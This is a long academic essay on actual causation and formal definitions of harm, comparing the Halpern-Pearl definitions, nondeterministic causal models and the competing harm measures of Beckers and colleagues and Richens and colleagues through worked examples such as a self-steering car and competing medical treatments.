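In the actual context both children throw, so every variable is 1 except BH. To test Suzy's throw, we hold BH at 0 and set ST to 0. Neither stone hits, and the bottle stays intact, which satisfies AC2. AC1 and AC3 also hold, so her throw caused the bottle to shatter. To test Billy's throw, we set BT to 0. Suzy's stone still hits, and the bottle shatters whichever other variables we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause. The two throws together satisfy AC2, but Suzy's throw satisfies it alone, so AC3 rules out the pair. By the same steps, Alice's theft caused Bob's loss, because we can hold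 fixed that Eve did not steal the clubs.

Halpern treats overdetermined outcomes differently. In another of his examples, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. Which companies count as causes depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

| Amount that kills the fish | But-for causes | Actual causes |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A, B | A, B |
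| 80 kg | A | A |
| 50 kg | None | A and B together |

In the last row, the fish survive only if neither company pollutes. Under the definition, the combination of the two companies is therefore the cause, and each company is part of a cause.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), by Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, points out that many definitions apply the but-for test after making a permissible change to the model. They differ in which changes they permit. The 2001 definition allowed the variables in W to take values they never actually had, which led to strange verdicts. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and fires his own gun and kills a prisoner. The 2001 definition counted A's loading the gun as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. Halpern's modified definition does not allow that contingency.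 He writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best we can do is show that a definition is useful.

### Different couplings

Suppose a patient receives the treatment and survives, so X=1 and Y=1. Without treatment, he would have survived in Model A and died in Model B. Neither model has a third variable to hold fixed, so the modified definition reduces to the but-for test. The treatment therefore caused his survival in Model B but not in Model A, which means the modified definition is subject to structural underdetermination.

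### Different variables

Verdicts can also change when the coupling doesn't. If we leave out the variables for whose stone hit, the bottle case has just one equation, in which the bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws. This equation treats the children symmetrically and has the same form as the one for the forest fire, so neither throw is a cause by itself, but the two together are. In the larger model, Suzy's throw is a cause by itself, even though both models give the same outcome for the bottle under every combination of throws.

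Halpern uses the fire example to show that adding variables can change what counts as a cause. If we add variables for whether lightning alone, the match alone or both together started the fire, lightning and the match become separate causes. If we add only the variable for "the match alone", lightning becomes the sole cause, and if we add only "lightning alone", the match does. Halpern considers this desirable, because including a mechanism in the model indicates that we care about it. That is reasonable for someone curious about how the fire started, but in court the arsonist's lawyer would have good reason to propose the model in which the match is not part of any cause.

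One way to limit this freedom is to admit only variables that someone could observe and set separately. "Billy's stone hits the bottle" qualifies because a bystander could catch the stone. "The match alone started the fire" qualifies if it refers to something physical, such as flames spreading from where the match fell. If it is only a label for "match and no lightning", nobody can change it while leaving the match and the lightning as they are, so no experiment can support an equation that describes what would happen if someone did.

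Halpern and Hitchcock argue in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) that because causality is relative to a model, whoever chooses the model has to justify it. They describe their principles for choosing variables as preliminary and say that applications will need far more. Halpern's *Actual Causality* (2016) has a chapter on modelling choices, including a section on the stability of causal verdicts.

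### Matching equations, different judgments

Sometimes the definition gives an answer that seems wrong even though nobody disputes the variables or the equations. In a story that Halpern takes from Hitchcock, Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. Assassin then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote, perhaps because he only wants to make Bodyguard look good. Victim drinks the coffee and survives. The definition counts the antidote as a cause of his survival, which seems wrong because without it there would have been no poison.

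If we assume that Billy throws and drop SH because it only copies ST, the bottle story has exactly the same equations as the coffee story.

| Variable | Bottle | Coffee | Equation | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Suzy throws | Bodyguard adds the antidote | Set by the context | 1 |
| Z | Billy's stone hits the bottle | The coffee contains no poison | Z = 1 − X | 0 |
| Y | The bottle shatters | Victim survives | Y = 1 if X = 1 or Z = 1 | 1 |

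In both stories, holding Z at 0 and setting X to 0 makes Y equal 0, so the definition counts X=1 as a cause of Y=1. This matches our intuition about the bottle but not about the coffee. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must give the same answer in both stories, so it cannot match our intuition about both.

Several authors have responded by adding information to the model. Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, argues that the standard approaches fail to distinguish a system's default states from deviations. He also offers his own theory, and Hitchcock (2009) presents counterexamples to it in a reply with the same main title. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations". *Causation, Production, and Dependence* includes a list of default values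 in the causal model.

Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible worlds by how normal they are. The imagined world that AC2 relies on counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. To make the antidote a cause of Victim's survival, we have to imagine Assassin poisoning coffee that contains no antidote, which contradicts the story. That world is abnormal, so the antidote is not a cause.

The bottle example raises a difficulty for this solution. Under the modified definition, we have to imagine that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's well-aimed stone still misses, which also contradicts the story. To keep Suzy's throw as a cause, we must rank this world at least as normal as the actual one, and nothing in the equations justifies that ranking. The 2001 definition avoids the difficulty because it can use an ordinary world in which neither child throws.

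More experiments would help most with the choice of variables. A camera can show whose stone hit the bottle, and a trial in which somebody catches Billy's stone can confirm the equation for BS. But no experiment confined to the treatment and the outcome can distinguish Model A from Model B, and no experiment can establish how normal a world is for the purpose of judging causes, because "normal" can mean "proper" as well as "frequent", and counting cases measures only frequency.

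### When an observed event settles the verdict

Observing an intermediate event can make the coupling irrelevant. Suppose X=x, W=w and Y=y all occurred, and experiments show that Y never equals y under do(X=x′, W=w). Then X=x was an actual cause of Y=y in every interventionally equivalent model. AC1 holds because the events occurred. AC2 holds because an outcome with probability zero under an intervention occurs in no context that has positive probability, so Y would have differed from y in the actual context, whichever it was. AC3 holds automatically for a single event.

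For example, suppose a post-mortem on the patient who died after treatment 2 finds that an allergic reaction killed him before the disease could. We add two variables to the model, one for whether he has a fatal reaction (1 in this case) and one for whether the disease kills him (0). He dies if either is 1. If we hold the second variable at 0 and withhold the treatment, he has no reaction and the disease doesn't kill him, so he survives. Treatment 2 therefore caused his death, even though he would have died without it. This reverses the result from the smaller model, in which giving treatment 2 rather than nothing did not cause his death.

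We reach this verdict without knowing whether he would have recovered untreated, which the survival rates leave completely open. His family can therefore be certain that the treatment caused his death without knowing whether he would have lived without it. Actual causation also gives a clear meaning to the claim that treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, because the treatment is an actual cause of death for all of that 20% under every coupling, however many of them would otherwise have lived.

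Software logs for AI agents often record the intermediate event. Suppose a log shows that an agent's command deleted a file a few minutes before a scheduled clean-up would have. If tests show that the file always survives when neither process deletes it, the agent's command caused the loss.

This argument requires the steps after the intermediate event to be deterministic. Suppose a drug raises a patient's blood pressure and he has a stroke, but 10% of patients with normal blood pressure also have strokes. Then the relevant probability is 10% instead of zero, and whether the drug caused this stroke may again depend on the coupling.

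It is harder to show that something was not a cause than that it was, because we have to check every set W to rule out a cause but need only one suitable set to establish one. Suppose Suzy hits the bottle 80% of the time whether or not Billy throws. His throw might still affect her aim, distracting her in some contexts and steadying her in equally many others. In a context where it steadied her, the bottle would have survived if he had not thrown, so his throw was a but-for cause. We can't detect this from her hit rate, so to clear Billy we have to assume that his throw does not affect her aim, or find that she never misses.

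### Unknown contexts and the probability of causation

We can use the definition to decide whether an event was a cause only once we have specified the whole context, which nobody observes. In practice, we have to assign probabilities to the contexts that fit the evidence, then add up the probabilities of those in which the event was a cause to get a probability of actual causation.

If the model contains only a binary action and a binary outcome, this is the same as the probability of necessity, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1 given the coins' results.

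The two probabilities differ when there is preemption. Halpern notes that the context can determine which stone arrives first. Suppose that both children threw, nobody was watching, and Suzy's stone arrives first in 70% of such contexts. Then the probability that her throw caused the bottle to shatter is 70%, but the probability of necessity is 0, because Billy's stone would have broken the bottle anyway. We could estimate the 70% by filming many pairs of throws, but a court would still have to decide which probability it was asking about.

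Every but-for cause is an actual cause, so the probability of actual causation is at least as high as the probability of necessity. Any lower limit on the probability of necessity, including the one behind the courts' doubled-risk rule, therefore also applies to the probability of actual causation. Upper limits do not carry over in this way, as the bottle example shows.

### When the context does not fix the outcome

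So far, every context has fixed one outcome for each action. Beckers (2024) drops this assumption in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*. In his models, an equation may allow several values for a variable even after we have specified the values of all its causes. To evaluate a counterfactual, we record what happened and then intervene. Any variable whose direct causes keep their actual values also keeps its own, and any other variable may take any value that its equation allows.

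Barbero (2023), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, uses essentially the same models as Beckers but defines counterfactuals differently. He suggests that Beckers's definition may be closer to the philosopher David Lewis's, which considers worlds that differ from ours only in that the supposition is true. He argues that only his own definition preserves the predictive power of causal statements.

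The coin problem reappears in these models in a new form. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes a patient who could receive either of two treatments, each of which sometimes works. He receives the standard one and does not recover. If the model has an arrow from treatment to recovery, he might have recovered on the other treatment. If it has no such arrow, changing the treatment does not change his actual outcome, so he still would not have recovered. Both models allow recovery and non-recovery under either treatment, so experiments cannot distinguish them.

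Beckers proves that if we knew the result of every possible experiment in every context, the only open question would be which further arrows to draw. If we also assumed determinism, that question would be settled too. Models A and B are deterministic and still indistinguishable, but they don't contradict this result, because Beckers supposes that experimenters can recognise a context and know what every experiment would produce in it, whereas nobody can see the coin E.

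He also proposes a new definition of actual causation. He bases it on the purpose of causal claims, which he thinks is to help people learn and communicate a causal model, and does not try to match intuitions case by case. An event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in some structural simplification of the model. To simplify a model, we delete arrows so that some variables no longer influence others, even indirectly, and let chance replace the lost influence.

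In the bottle case, we can delete the arrow from BH to BS. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's stone hits it, and otherwise it may or may not shatter. Without her throw, the bottle might have stayed intact, so her throw is a cause. No permitted deletion makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw.

The new definition gives almost the same verdicts as Beckers's earlier definition, but it handles an extra variable better in one case. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw and Billy breaks the bottle. If the model includes a variable for whether Suzy's aim is accurate, her failure to throw is a cause of the bottle's breaking under the earlier definition but not under the new one.

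The "might" condition is easy to satisfy. If we replace the coins with a nondeterministic model, treatment is a cause of survival for every treated patient who survives when the model has an arrow from X to Y, and for none of them when it does not. The experimental results are the same in both cases, so whether treatment counts as a cause depends entirely on whether the model includes the arrow.

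Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, attach probabilities to the possible values. If there are no hidden variables, the model includes every cause of survival and the remaining variation is pure chance. A patient's outcome under treatment is then independent of how he would have fared without it, so the probability of necessity has a single value, P(Y=0 | X=0). For the coins this is ½, midway between Model A's 0 and Model B's 1. An unnoticed infection that affected both outcomes would make the assumption of no hidden variables false.

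Watson and Beckers prove that, once hidden causes are allowed, nondeterministic and deterministic models permit exactly the same joint distributions of the action and its potential outcomes. Allowing nondeterminism alone therefore leaves the bounds on the probability of necessity unchanged.

Watson and Beckers narrow them by adding assumptions that only nondeterministic models can satisfy. One is a margin, which keeps the probability of every outcome at least a set distance from 0 and 1, whatever the hidden causes. For example, if every patient's chance of survival lies between 10% and 90% under either action, their formula and the coins' results put the probability of necessity between 0.18 and 0.82. Data can show that a margin is too wide, as a treatment that saves 95% of patients would for this one. But the coins' results are compatible with every margin below 50%, and the closer the margin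 is to 50%, the closer the probability of necessity must be to ½.

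## Harm as causing an outcome below a default utility

Actions cause good outcomes as well as bad ones, so a definition of harm needs a standard of good and bad in addition to a definition of causation. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* provides this standard by adding to the causal model a utility u(o) for every outcome o and a default utility d, usually the level of well-being the person could reasonably expect. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than the default.

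### The conditions for harm

Suppose the agent takes action X=x and outcome O=o follows. The action harms the person if two conditions hold for some alternative action x′ and some outcome o′:

- **H1.** u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default.
- **H2.** X=x rather than X=x′ is an actual cause of O=o rather than O=o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

The action strictly harms the person if a further condition also holds:

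- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would have led to.

The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ because H2 uses the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets us hold other variables fixed when we switch to x′, whereas in H3 we hold nothing fixed.

H1 separates harming people from failing to benefit them. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. H2 requires that a better outcome was possible. Without H2, a surgeon who gave an incurable patient temporary relief would count as harming him, because the patient would still be below the default of full health.

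Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the definition into a number. The harm relative to x′ and o′ is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

and the harm of the action is the largest value of this expression over every x′ and o′ that meet the causal part of H2. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. Alice has only $5 in cash and leaves $1. The harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 rather than 0.19, because $5 was the most she could have given. If she has $30, a tip of $20 does no harm, although an agent maximising the waiter's utility would hand over all $30.

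The default can also change which action does the least harm. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery cures 90% of such patients (utility 1) and kills the rest (utility 0). With a default of 1, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.45 for medication and 0.05 for surgery. The reasoning in *Quantifying Harm* leaves out the cap at what the other option would have achieved, so it would give 0.5 and 0.1, but the ranking is the same. If the patient has grown used to the medication, 0.5 is a reasonable default. Medication then does no harm, while surgery still has an expected harm of 0.05, so surgery becomes the more harmful option.

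### A car that steers into a fence

The main example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* is an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The manufacturer allows drivers 10 seconds to react to an alert, but the collision is 8 seconds away. The autonomous car steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, and injures him, though much less severely than hitting the stationary car would have. Bob says he could have swerved around the stationary car and escaped unhurt if his car had alerted him.

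Let C be 1 if there is a stationary car ahead, F be 1 if the system steers towards the fence, and FH and CH be 1 if the car hits the fence or the stationary car. Bob's outcome O is also his utility. The equations are:

- F = C.
- FH = F.
- CH = 1 if C = 1 and FH = 0.
- O = 0.5 if FH = 1, O = 0 if CH = 1 and FH = 0, and O = 1 if the car hits nothing.

In the actual case, C=1, F=1, FH=1, CH=0 and O=0.5. If we hold CH at 0, so that the car does not hit the obstacle, and set F to 0, so that it does not steer into the fence, then the car hits nothing and O=1. Steering into the fence therefore caused Bob to be injured rather than unhurt. If the default is that he is unhurt, the system harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because if we set F to 0 and hold nothing fixed, the car hits the obstacle and O=0, which is worse than the actual outcome.

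Bob's complaint amounts to adding a third option, F=2, in which the system alerts him. If he is right about his driving, this option leads to O=1 with nothing held fixed, so H3 holds and the system strictly harmed him.

| Options in the model | Default utility | Harm | Strict harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, or steer into the fence | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| The same, or alert Bob, who would escape | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
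| The same, or alert Bob, who would crash | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Any of these | 0.5 | 0 | No |

The intermediate variables FH and CH matter too. If we leave them out and let O depend directly on C and F, there is nothing to hold fixed. With only two options, the alternative to hitting the fence is then a worse crash, so the system did no harm.

When there are only two options, the manufacturer can admit that the system harmed Bob and still defend it, because, as *A Causal Analysis of Harm* points out, whenever an action harms someone but does not strictly harm them, the alternative would have strictly harmed them. The definition is meant here to show where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, not to settle which of them is right.

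Experiments could settle part of that disagreement. Steering into the fence leads to the same injury whatever the driver's skill, so the injury is not evidence of how Bob would have responded to an alert. The probability that he would have escaped is therefore the share of comparable drivers who escape after an alert, which the manufacturer could estimate in a simulator. If that share is 30%, so is the probability that the system strictly harmed him. But a simulator can't settle whether someone in a car heading for a collision should expect to walk away unhurt.

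People sometimes disagree about whether an option exists. In another example from the same paper, Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast-moving river and breaks her arm. If the model contains no way to rescue Betty without breaking her arm, Veronica did not harm her. If the model does contain one, Veronica harmed Betty when the default is a rescue without injury, but not when the default is that Betty drowns.

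### Where the 16% and 20% come from

Before acting, an agent does not know the context, so Beckers and colleagues first consider averaging the harm over contexts, weighted by their probabilities. They acknowledge that the equations may also be uncertain, but set this aside "for ease of exposition". Structural underdetermination is uncertainty about the equations. If a treated patient dies and the default is survival, the treatment caused no harm in Model A and a harm of 1 in Model B.

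The same uncertainty affects their analysis of the two-treatments case, in which 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive under either treatment. They use a cure as the default because effective treatments exist, so the harm of each option is the probability that it causes a death.

Treatment 2 harms 20% of patients. Everyone who dies after receiving it dies of the drug before the disease can kill them, so the drug caused these deaths under every coupling, as in the post-mortem example.

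Treatment 1 either cures a patient or does nothing, so the 20% who die after receiving it would also have died untreated. Only treatment 2 could have saved them. If the effects of the two treatments are independent, treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them, or 16% of all patients (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). Beckers and colleagues conclude that treatment 1 did not harm the remaining 4%, who would have died whatever the doctor did.

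They offer independence only as an example of how to assign the probabilities. The survival rates are also compatible with other couplings. Let s be the share of patients who die whichever treatment they receive. This share can be anything from 0 to 0.2, and the harm is 0.2 − s for treatment 1, 0.2 for treatment 2 and 0.5 − s for no treatment.

| Die whichever treatment they receive (s) | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 | Harm of no treatment |
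|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the same patients die on both) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.04 (independent effects) | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 0 (no patient dies on both) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Treatment 1 is never more harmful than treatment 2, but the two can be equally harmful, and a trial of survival cannot determine s. Under this definition, the harm of treatment 2 is therefore determined, but the harm of treatment 1, which was exactly 0 under the definition of Richens and colleagues, no longer is.

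The 16% also depends on how treatment 2 works. Beckers and colleagues write that for the remaining 4% there is no event we can hold fixed to get a different outcome, but they do not give the equations. They are right if treatment 2 does nothing about the disease in the patients it kills. Suppose instead that it clears the disease in everyone and kills some patients through an allergic reaction. A patient who died after treatment 1 had no such reaction. If we hold the absence of a reaction fixed and switch him to treatment 2, he recovers, so treatment 1 caused his death. Treatment 1's harm is then 20% under every coupling, the same as treatment 2's. Doctors could find out which mechanism is correct by giving allergic patients treatment 2 with a drug that blocks the reaction.

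### The dispute with Richens and colleagues

Beckers and colleagues object that the rival definition uses but-for causation, compares each treatment only with no treatment, and takes no treatment as the default.

But-for causation fails in cases of preemption, such as that of the two thieves. Richens and colleagues handle these cases by blocking selected causal paths. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* objects that they do not explain how to choose the paths, so a modeller can pick paths that give the desired result. Richens and colleagues reply that the path is an input to the question, as it is when statisticians measure a treatment's effect along one path, and that the default utility is an input too.

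They also argue that actual causation is too permissive, because being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. In their main counterexample, a soldier is drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier is shot dead.

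The first sharpshooter shoots if the officer attempts a rescue (S₁ = R), and the second shoots if the officer doesn't (S₂ = 1 − R). The soldier lives only if R = 1 and neither sharpshooter shoots. In the actual case, R = 0, S₁ = 0 and S₂ = 1. If we hold S₁ at 0 and set R to 1, nobody shoots and the soldier lives, so the officer's inaction caused the death. The default must be higher than the utility of death, since otherwise the sharpshooter who fired would not have harmed the soldier. The definition therefore implies that the officer also harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. H3 doesn't prevent this result, because it holds when the alternative would have been equally bad.

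The 2024 journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* responds with a simpler case. An officer must decide whether to order two soldiers to shoot someone. One soldier is a spy who will do the opposite of what he is told, so the victim dies either way. Saying that the officer caused the death sounds right if he gave the order and much less right if he did not, although the causal structure is the same. The paper suggests that the moral difference between giving the order and withholding it could be used to explain this, but it sets the problem aside because it concerns causation in general rather than harm in particular.

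That description of the problem is fair, but the problem still affects the analysis of harm. The allergic patient who died after treatment 1 is in the same position as the drowning soldier. In both cases the alternative would have triggered a new threat, and there is harm under the definition only because it holds fixed that the threat never arose. Anyone who thinks the officer did no harm has the same reason to reject the 20% figure for treatment 1.

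The argument about pairwise comparison depends on what doctors mean by a harmful drug. Richens and colleagues observe that taking the largest harm over all alternatives compares each patient's outcome with the best available option for that patient. They accept this standard for a doctor who can see the whole context. But when a drug helps some patients less than a rival would, people usually call it less effective for them, not harmful. Before treatment 2 exists, treatment 1 harms nobody on either definition. Once treatment 2 is available, the harm of treatment 1 rises to 16%, although the patients who receive it fare the same as before. Each new option also adds an unobserved outcome for every patient, which gives the coupling another way to affect the result.

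On the choice of default, Beckers and colleagues find it unacceptable that a hospital could avoid all harm by treating nobody, and that no treatment would then be preferable to treatment 2. No treatment is preferable if the hospital's sole aim is to minimise harm, but under the harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues, it is preferable only if harm aversion is above 3. If the default utility is that of a cure, leaving patients untreated harms at least 30% of them, which is more than either treatment harms under any coupling.

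*A Causal Analysis of Harm* adds the case of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues call this a misconception, because a default action is only a baseline and any action trivially does no harm compared with itself. To find out whether the drug hurt the patient, they say one should compare it with no treatment.

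They argue that a default utility carries a stronger commitment, because it implies that nobody who ends up at or above it was harmed. Suppose Bob has $1 and Alice steals $50 from him through his credit card. Eve takes pity on him and gives him $50. If the default is the $1 he started with, he is not below it, so H1 fails and the theft did no harm. To count the theft as a harm of 50, we would have to set the default at $51 or more, which is more than Bob had any reason to expect.

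### Weighting probabilities and computing harm

Beckers and colleagues doubt that averaging harm always gives the right answer. In one of their examples, a manufacturer must set its driverless cars to travel at either the speed limit or 80% of it. A trip at the limit has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, and slowing down halves the risk. A quick, safe trip has utility 1, a slow, safe trip has utility 0.9, and death has utility −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, but most people prefer to travel at the limit.

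To account for this, they replace the probability of each context with a weight, w(P), before adding up the harms. If w treats a chance of one in two million as 0 and near-certainty as 1, the weighted harm is 0 for driving at the speed limit and 0.1 for driving slowly. People tend to overweight small probabilities of unfamiliar dangers such as terrorism, so for these w would have to raise small probabilities instead.

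The weights apply to single contexts, so the weighted harm depends on how finely the model divides contexts. If we add to the noise 21 coin tosses that affect no actual or counterfactual outcome, every context has a probability below one in two million. A weighting function that assigns zero weight to probabilities that small then gives every action a weighted harm of 0. Weighting the total probability of each amount of harm would avoid this.

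Computing harm is also hard in the worst case. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action harmed someone in a given context is DP-complete. Solving a DP problem requires showing both that one thing exists (here, a better outcome and a set of variables to hold fixed) and that another does not (a smaller cause). Calculating the amount of harm is complete for a related class, FP^NP[log n]. Both tasks probably take time exponential in the number of variables. With 30 variables, there are about a billion sets one could hold fixed.

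Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough for an exhaustive search. Richens and colleagues disagree, because even their simple dose study has a continuous range of actions and outcomes, and most machine learning problems are far larger. Beckers and colleagues say that but-for causation is often enough, in which case there are no sets to search and the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of alternative actions.

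## Whether avoiding harm requires untestable counterfactuals

Both definitions of harm need counterfactuals that experiments may not determine. An agent's designers might try to avoid these by using a factual objective, which scores only the context, action and outcome that occur, so that designers can estimate it from data. Examples include expected utility and a reward that clinicians lower whenever a treatment looks dangerous. Richens and colleagues argue that every factual objective leads to needless harm in some environment. In medicine, some statisticians take the opposite view, that doctors should decide from factual outcomes alone and that counterfactuals mislead them.

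### The argument against factual objectives

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. (This term is unrelated to condition H3 for strict harm.) An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if some policy that maximises it sometimes takes a strictly harmful action there. This standard rules out only harm that brings no gain in expected utility.

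The argument has four premises:

1. A safe objective must not be strictly harmful in any environment that could result from a change in how actions lead to outcomes. The agent may retrain after the change, but its designers do not rewrite the objective.
2. The person's utility depends on outcomes as well as actions. For the default and two other actions, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of either of the others.
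3. The expected value of a factual objective for an action depends only on that action's own outcome distribution.
4. The expected harm of an action also depends on how its outcomes are coupled with those of the default.

The conclusion, their Theorem 4, is that for every factual objective there is an environment in which it is strictly harmful.

The proof compares environments that differ only in the coupling. Suppose the survival rate is 50% under the default, under action 1 and under action 2. If the three outcomes are independent, each action has an expected harm of 0.25, the share of patients who would survive under the default but die under the action. We can change the coupling between action 1 and the default without changing any survival rate. Call the environment High if this change raises the expected harm of action 1, and Low if the change reduces it.

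| Environment | Survival under each option | Harm of action 1 | Harm of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Low | 50% | 0.15 | 0.25 |

An agent choosing between the two actions should take action 2 in High and action 1 in Low. But under a factual objective, each action's expected value is the same in High as in Low, so the objective ranks the actions the same way in both. If it prefers one action, it is wrong in one of the environments, and if it ranks them equally, it permits the more harmful action in both. When the two actions initially differ in harm, the proof mixes the more harmful one with the default until their harms are equal, then proceeds the same way.

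A factual objective can still work in a single environment. If designers know the expected harm of each action, they can subtract λ times that amount from the action's reward, and the agent will make the same choices as one that maximises the harm-penalised utility. Richens and colleagues similarly suggest that, in the two-treatments case, designers could score a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. The theorem shows that no such adjustment works in every environment.

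Richens and colleagues' practical example is an agent that chooses doses of aripiprazole by maximising average improvement minus a penalty on variance. In the original dose study, variance grows with the dose, so the agent picks a dose below 19.3 mg and does less harm than it would at 19.3 mg. They then add noise that shrinks as the dose rises, and state that the agent now picks a dose with less benefit and more harm than 19.3 mg.

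With their parameters, the agent picks a dose between about 16.7 and 19.3 mg, and which dose in that range does more harm depends on the coupling. If we keep each of a patient's noise terms the same at every dose, as their equation implies, the expected harm is 0.59 points at 17 mg and 0.87 at 19.3 mg, so the lower dose is less harmful. If we merge the terms into one, as their formula for expected harm requires, the figures are 0.14 and 0.10, so the order reverses. Both versions predict the same trial results.

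### Agents that learn their causal model

Richens and colleagues also prove that maximising the harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful in any environment. The proof assumes that the agent calculates harm with the true structural causal model.

If the agent instead has to learn its model from experiments, it can't distinguish High from Low, because every experiment gives the same result in both. An agent that starts with the same assumptions in each case will therefore learn the same model and choose the same action, which is wrong in one of them. Richens and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from their proof, which applies to any rule that receives only interventional data, whether or not the rule calculates counterfactuals.

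The upper limit on harm, which Richens and colleagues advise falling back on, doesn't help the agent choose, because it is 0.5 for each action in both High and Low.

The theorem is therefore an argument for knowing the mechanism. Counterfactual reasoning helps only if the agent has that knowledge, but it makes the knowledge easier to use. If a pharmacologist discovers that treatment 2 kills people through an allergy unrelated to their disease, an agent with a causal model can add this fact and recalculate the harm, whereas an agent with a factual objective has to wait for its designers to change the objective.

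### Always choosing the default

At least one factual objective is never strictly harmful. It scores 1 for the default action and 0 for every other action, so the agent always picks the default. Richens and colleagues show in a lemma that the default has zero expected harm in every environment, because it is compared with itself. Harm can't be negative, so no alternative is less harmful, and the default is therefore never strictly harmful by their definition.

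This contradicts Theorem 4 as stated. The proof avoids the problem by making the agent choose between two non-default actions, or between one of them and a mixture. But the theorem doesn't mention this restriction, and it allows only changes in how actions lead to outcomes, which do not remove options. The restriction is essential in High and Low. The default offers the same survival rate with no harm, so an agent that prefers the default in a tie makes no mistake in either environment.

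A small change to the argument fixes most of the problem. Suppose an objective rates action 1 at least as highly as the default when 80% survive under action 1 and 50% under the default. Now keep these rates and let 80% also survive under action 2, as in the two-treatments case. At least one of the two actions then maximises the objective, even when the default is available. The harm of each action can be anything from 0 to 0.2, so we can choose a coupling in which a maximising action has a harm of 0.2 and the other action has none, which makes the objective strictly harmful.

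The same argument works for any survival rates strictly between 0 and 1. With these three options, a factual objective can therefore avoid strict harm in every environment only if it ranks the default first whatever the survival rates are. If the default is no treatment, a hospital using such an objective would leave every patient untreated, including those with a disease that treatment nearly always cures.

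The repaired theorem still depends on ties. An action with more expected utility than every alternative can't be strictly harmful, so an agent that maximises expected utility can choose a strictly harmful action only when options tie for the highest expected utility. If treatment 2 saved 80.1% of patients and treatment 1 saved 80%, choosing treatment 2 would not be strictly harmful, however many patients it killed who would otherwise have lived. Most people who worry about harm want to know how much survival to give up to avoid it, which the theorem doesn't address.

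### Telling deaths apart

A factual objective can handle the two-treatments case if a post-mortem can tell whether the disease or the drug killed the patient. The case looks hard because the outcome is only survival or death, but Richens and colleagues introduce it by saying that the deaths have different causes, "doctor or disease". Designers can therefore record three outcomes and score survival as 1, death from the disease as 0 and death from the drug as −c. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.2c, with every number taken from data. The agent prefers treatment 1 for any positive c, whatever the coupling.

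This captures much of the original intuition. Many people object to treatment 2 because it kills patients, and they may not care whether some of those patients would have died of the disease anyway. Like the harm measure of Beckers and colleagues, the penalty applies to every patient the drug kills, not only to those who would have recovered untreated. The same method suits software agents, because designers can penalise "the agent's command deleted the file" more heavily than "the file was lost".

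This method works less well when the harm leaves no distinctive trace. If a chemical makes a common cancer more common, a pathologist may be unable to say which tumours it caused. The method also fails when a treatment prevents recovery. Suppose a drug suppresses the immune system, and a patient dies of an infection they would otherwise have fought off. The pathologist attributes the death to disease, so the objective applies no penalty.

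Theorem 4 also applies to finer outcomes. Suppose everyone who dies on treatment 1 would have recovered untreated, while treatment 2 kills only patients who would have died anyway. The three-outcome objective still ranks treatment 1 higher, although treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.2 and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0. Such an environment is possible but strange. The theorem does not establish how often an agent would encounter one, and designers who know the pharmacology may reasonably ignore the possibility.

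### The dispute over treatment decisions

Researchers in medical statistics are having a similar argument about doctors. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue that doctors should consider more than a drug's average effect. They distinguish the probability of benefit, the share of patients who would survive only with the drug, from the probability of harm, the share who would survive only without it. As with expected benefit and harm, subtracting the second from the first gives the average effect.

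They begin with a trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Suppose a survey then finds that when patients choose for themselves, everyone survives. The drug must then have some effect, because if it did nothing, letting patients choose could not have prevented the deaths seen in the trial. This is an extreme case of how Tian and Pearl narrow the possibilities by combining trial results with records of people's own choices.

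Their main example is a drug for a deadly disease. Men and women have the same results in the trial, but their results differ in a later survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug.

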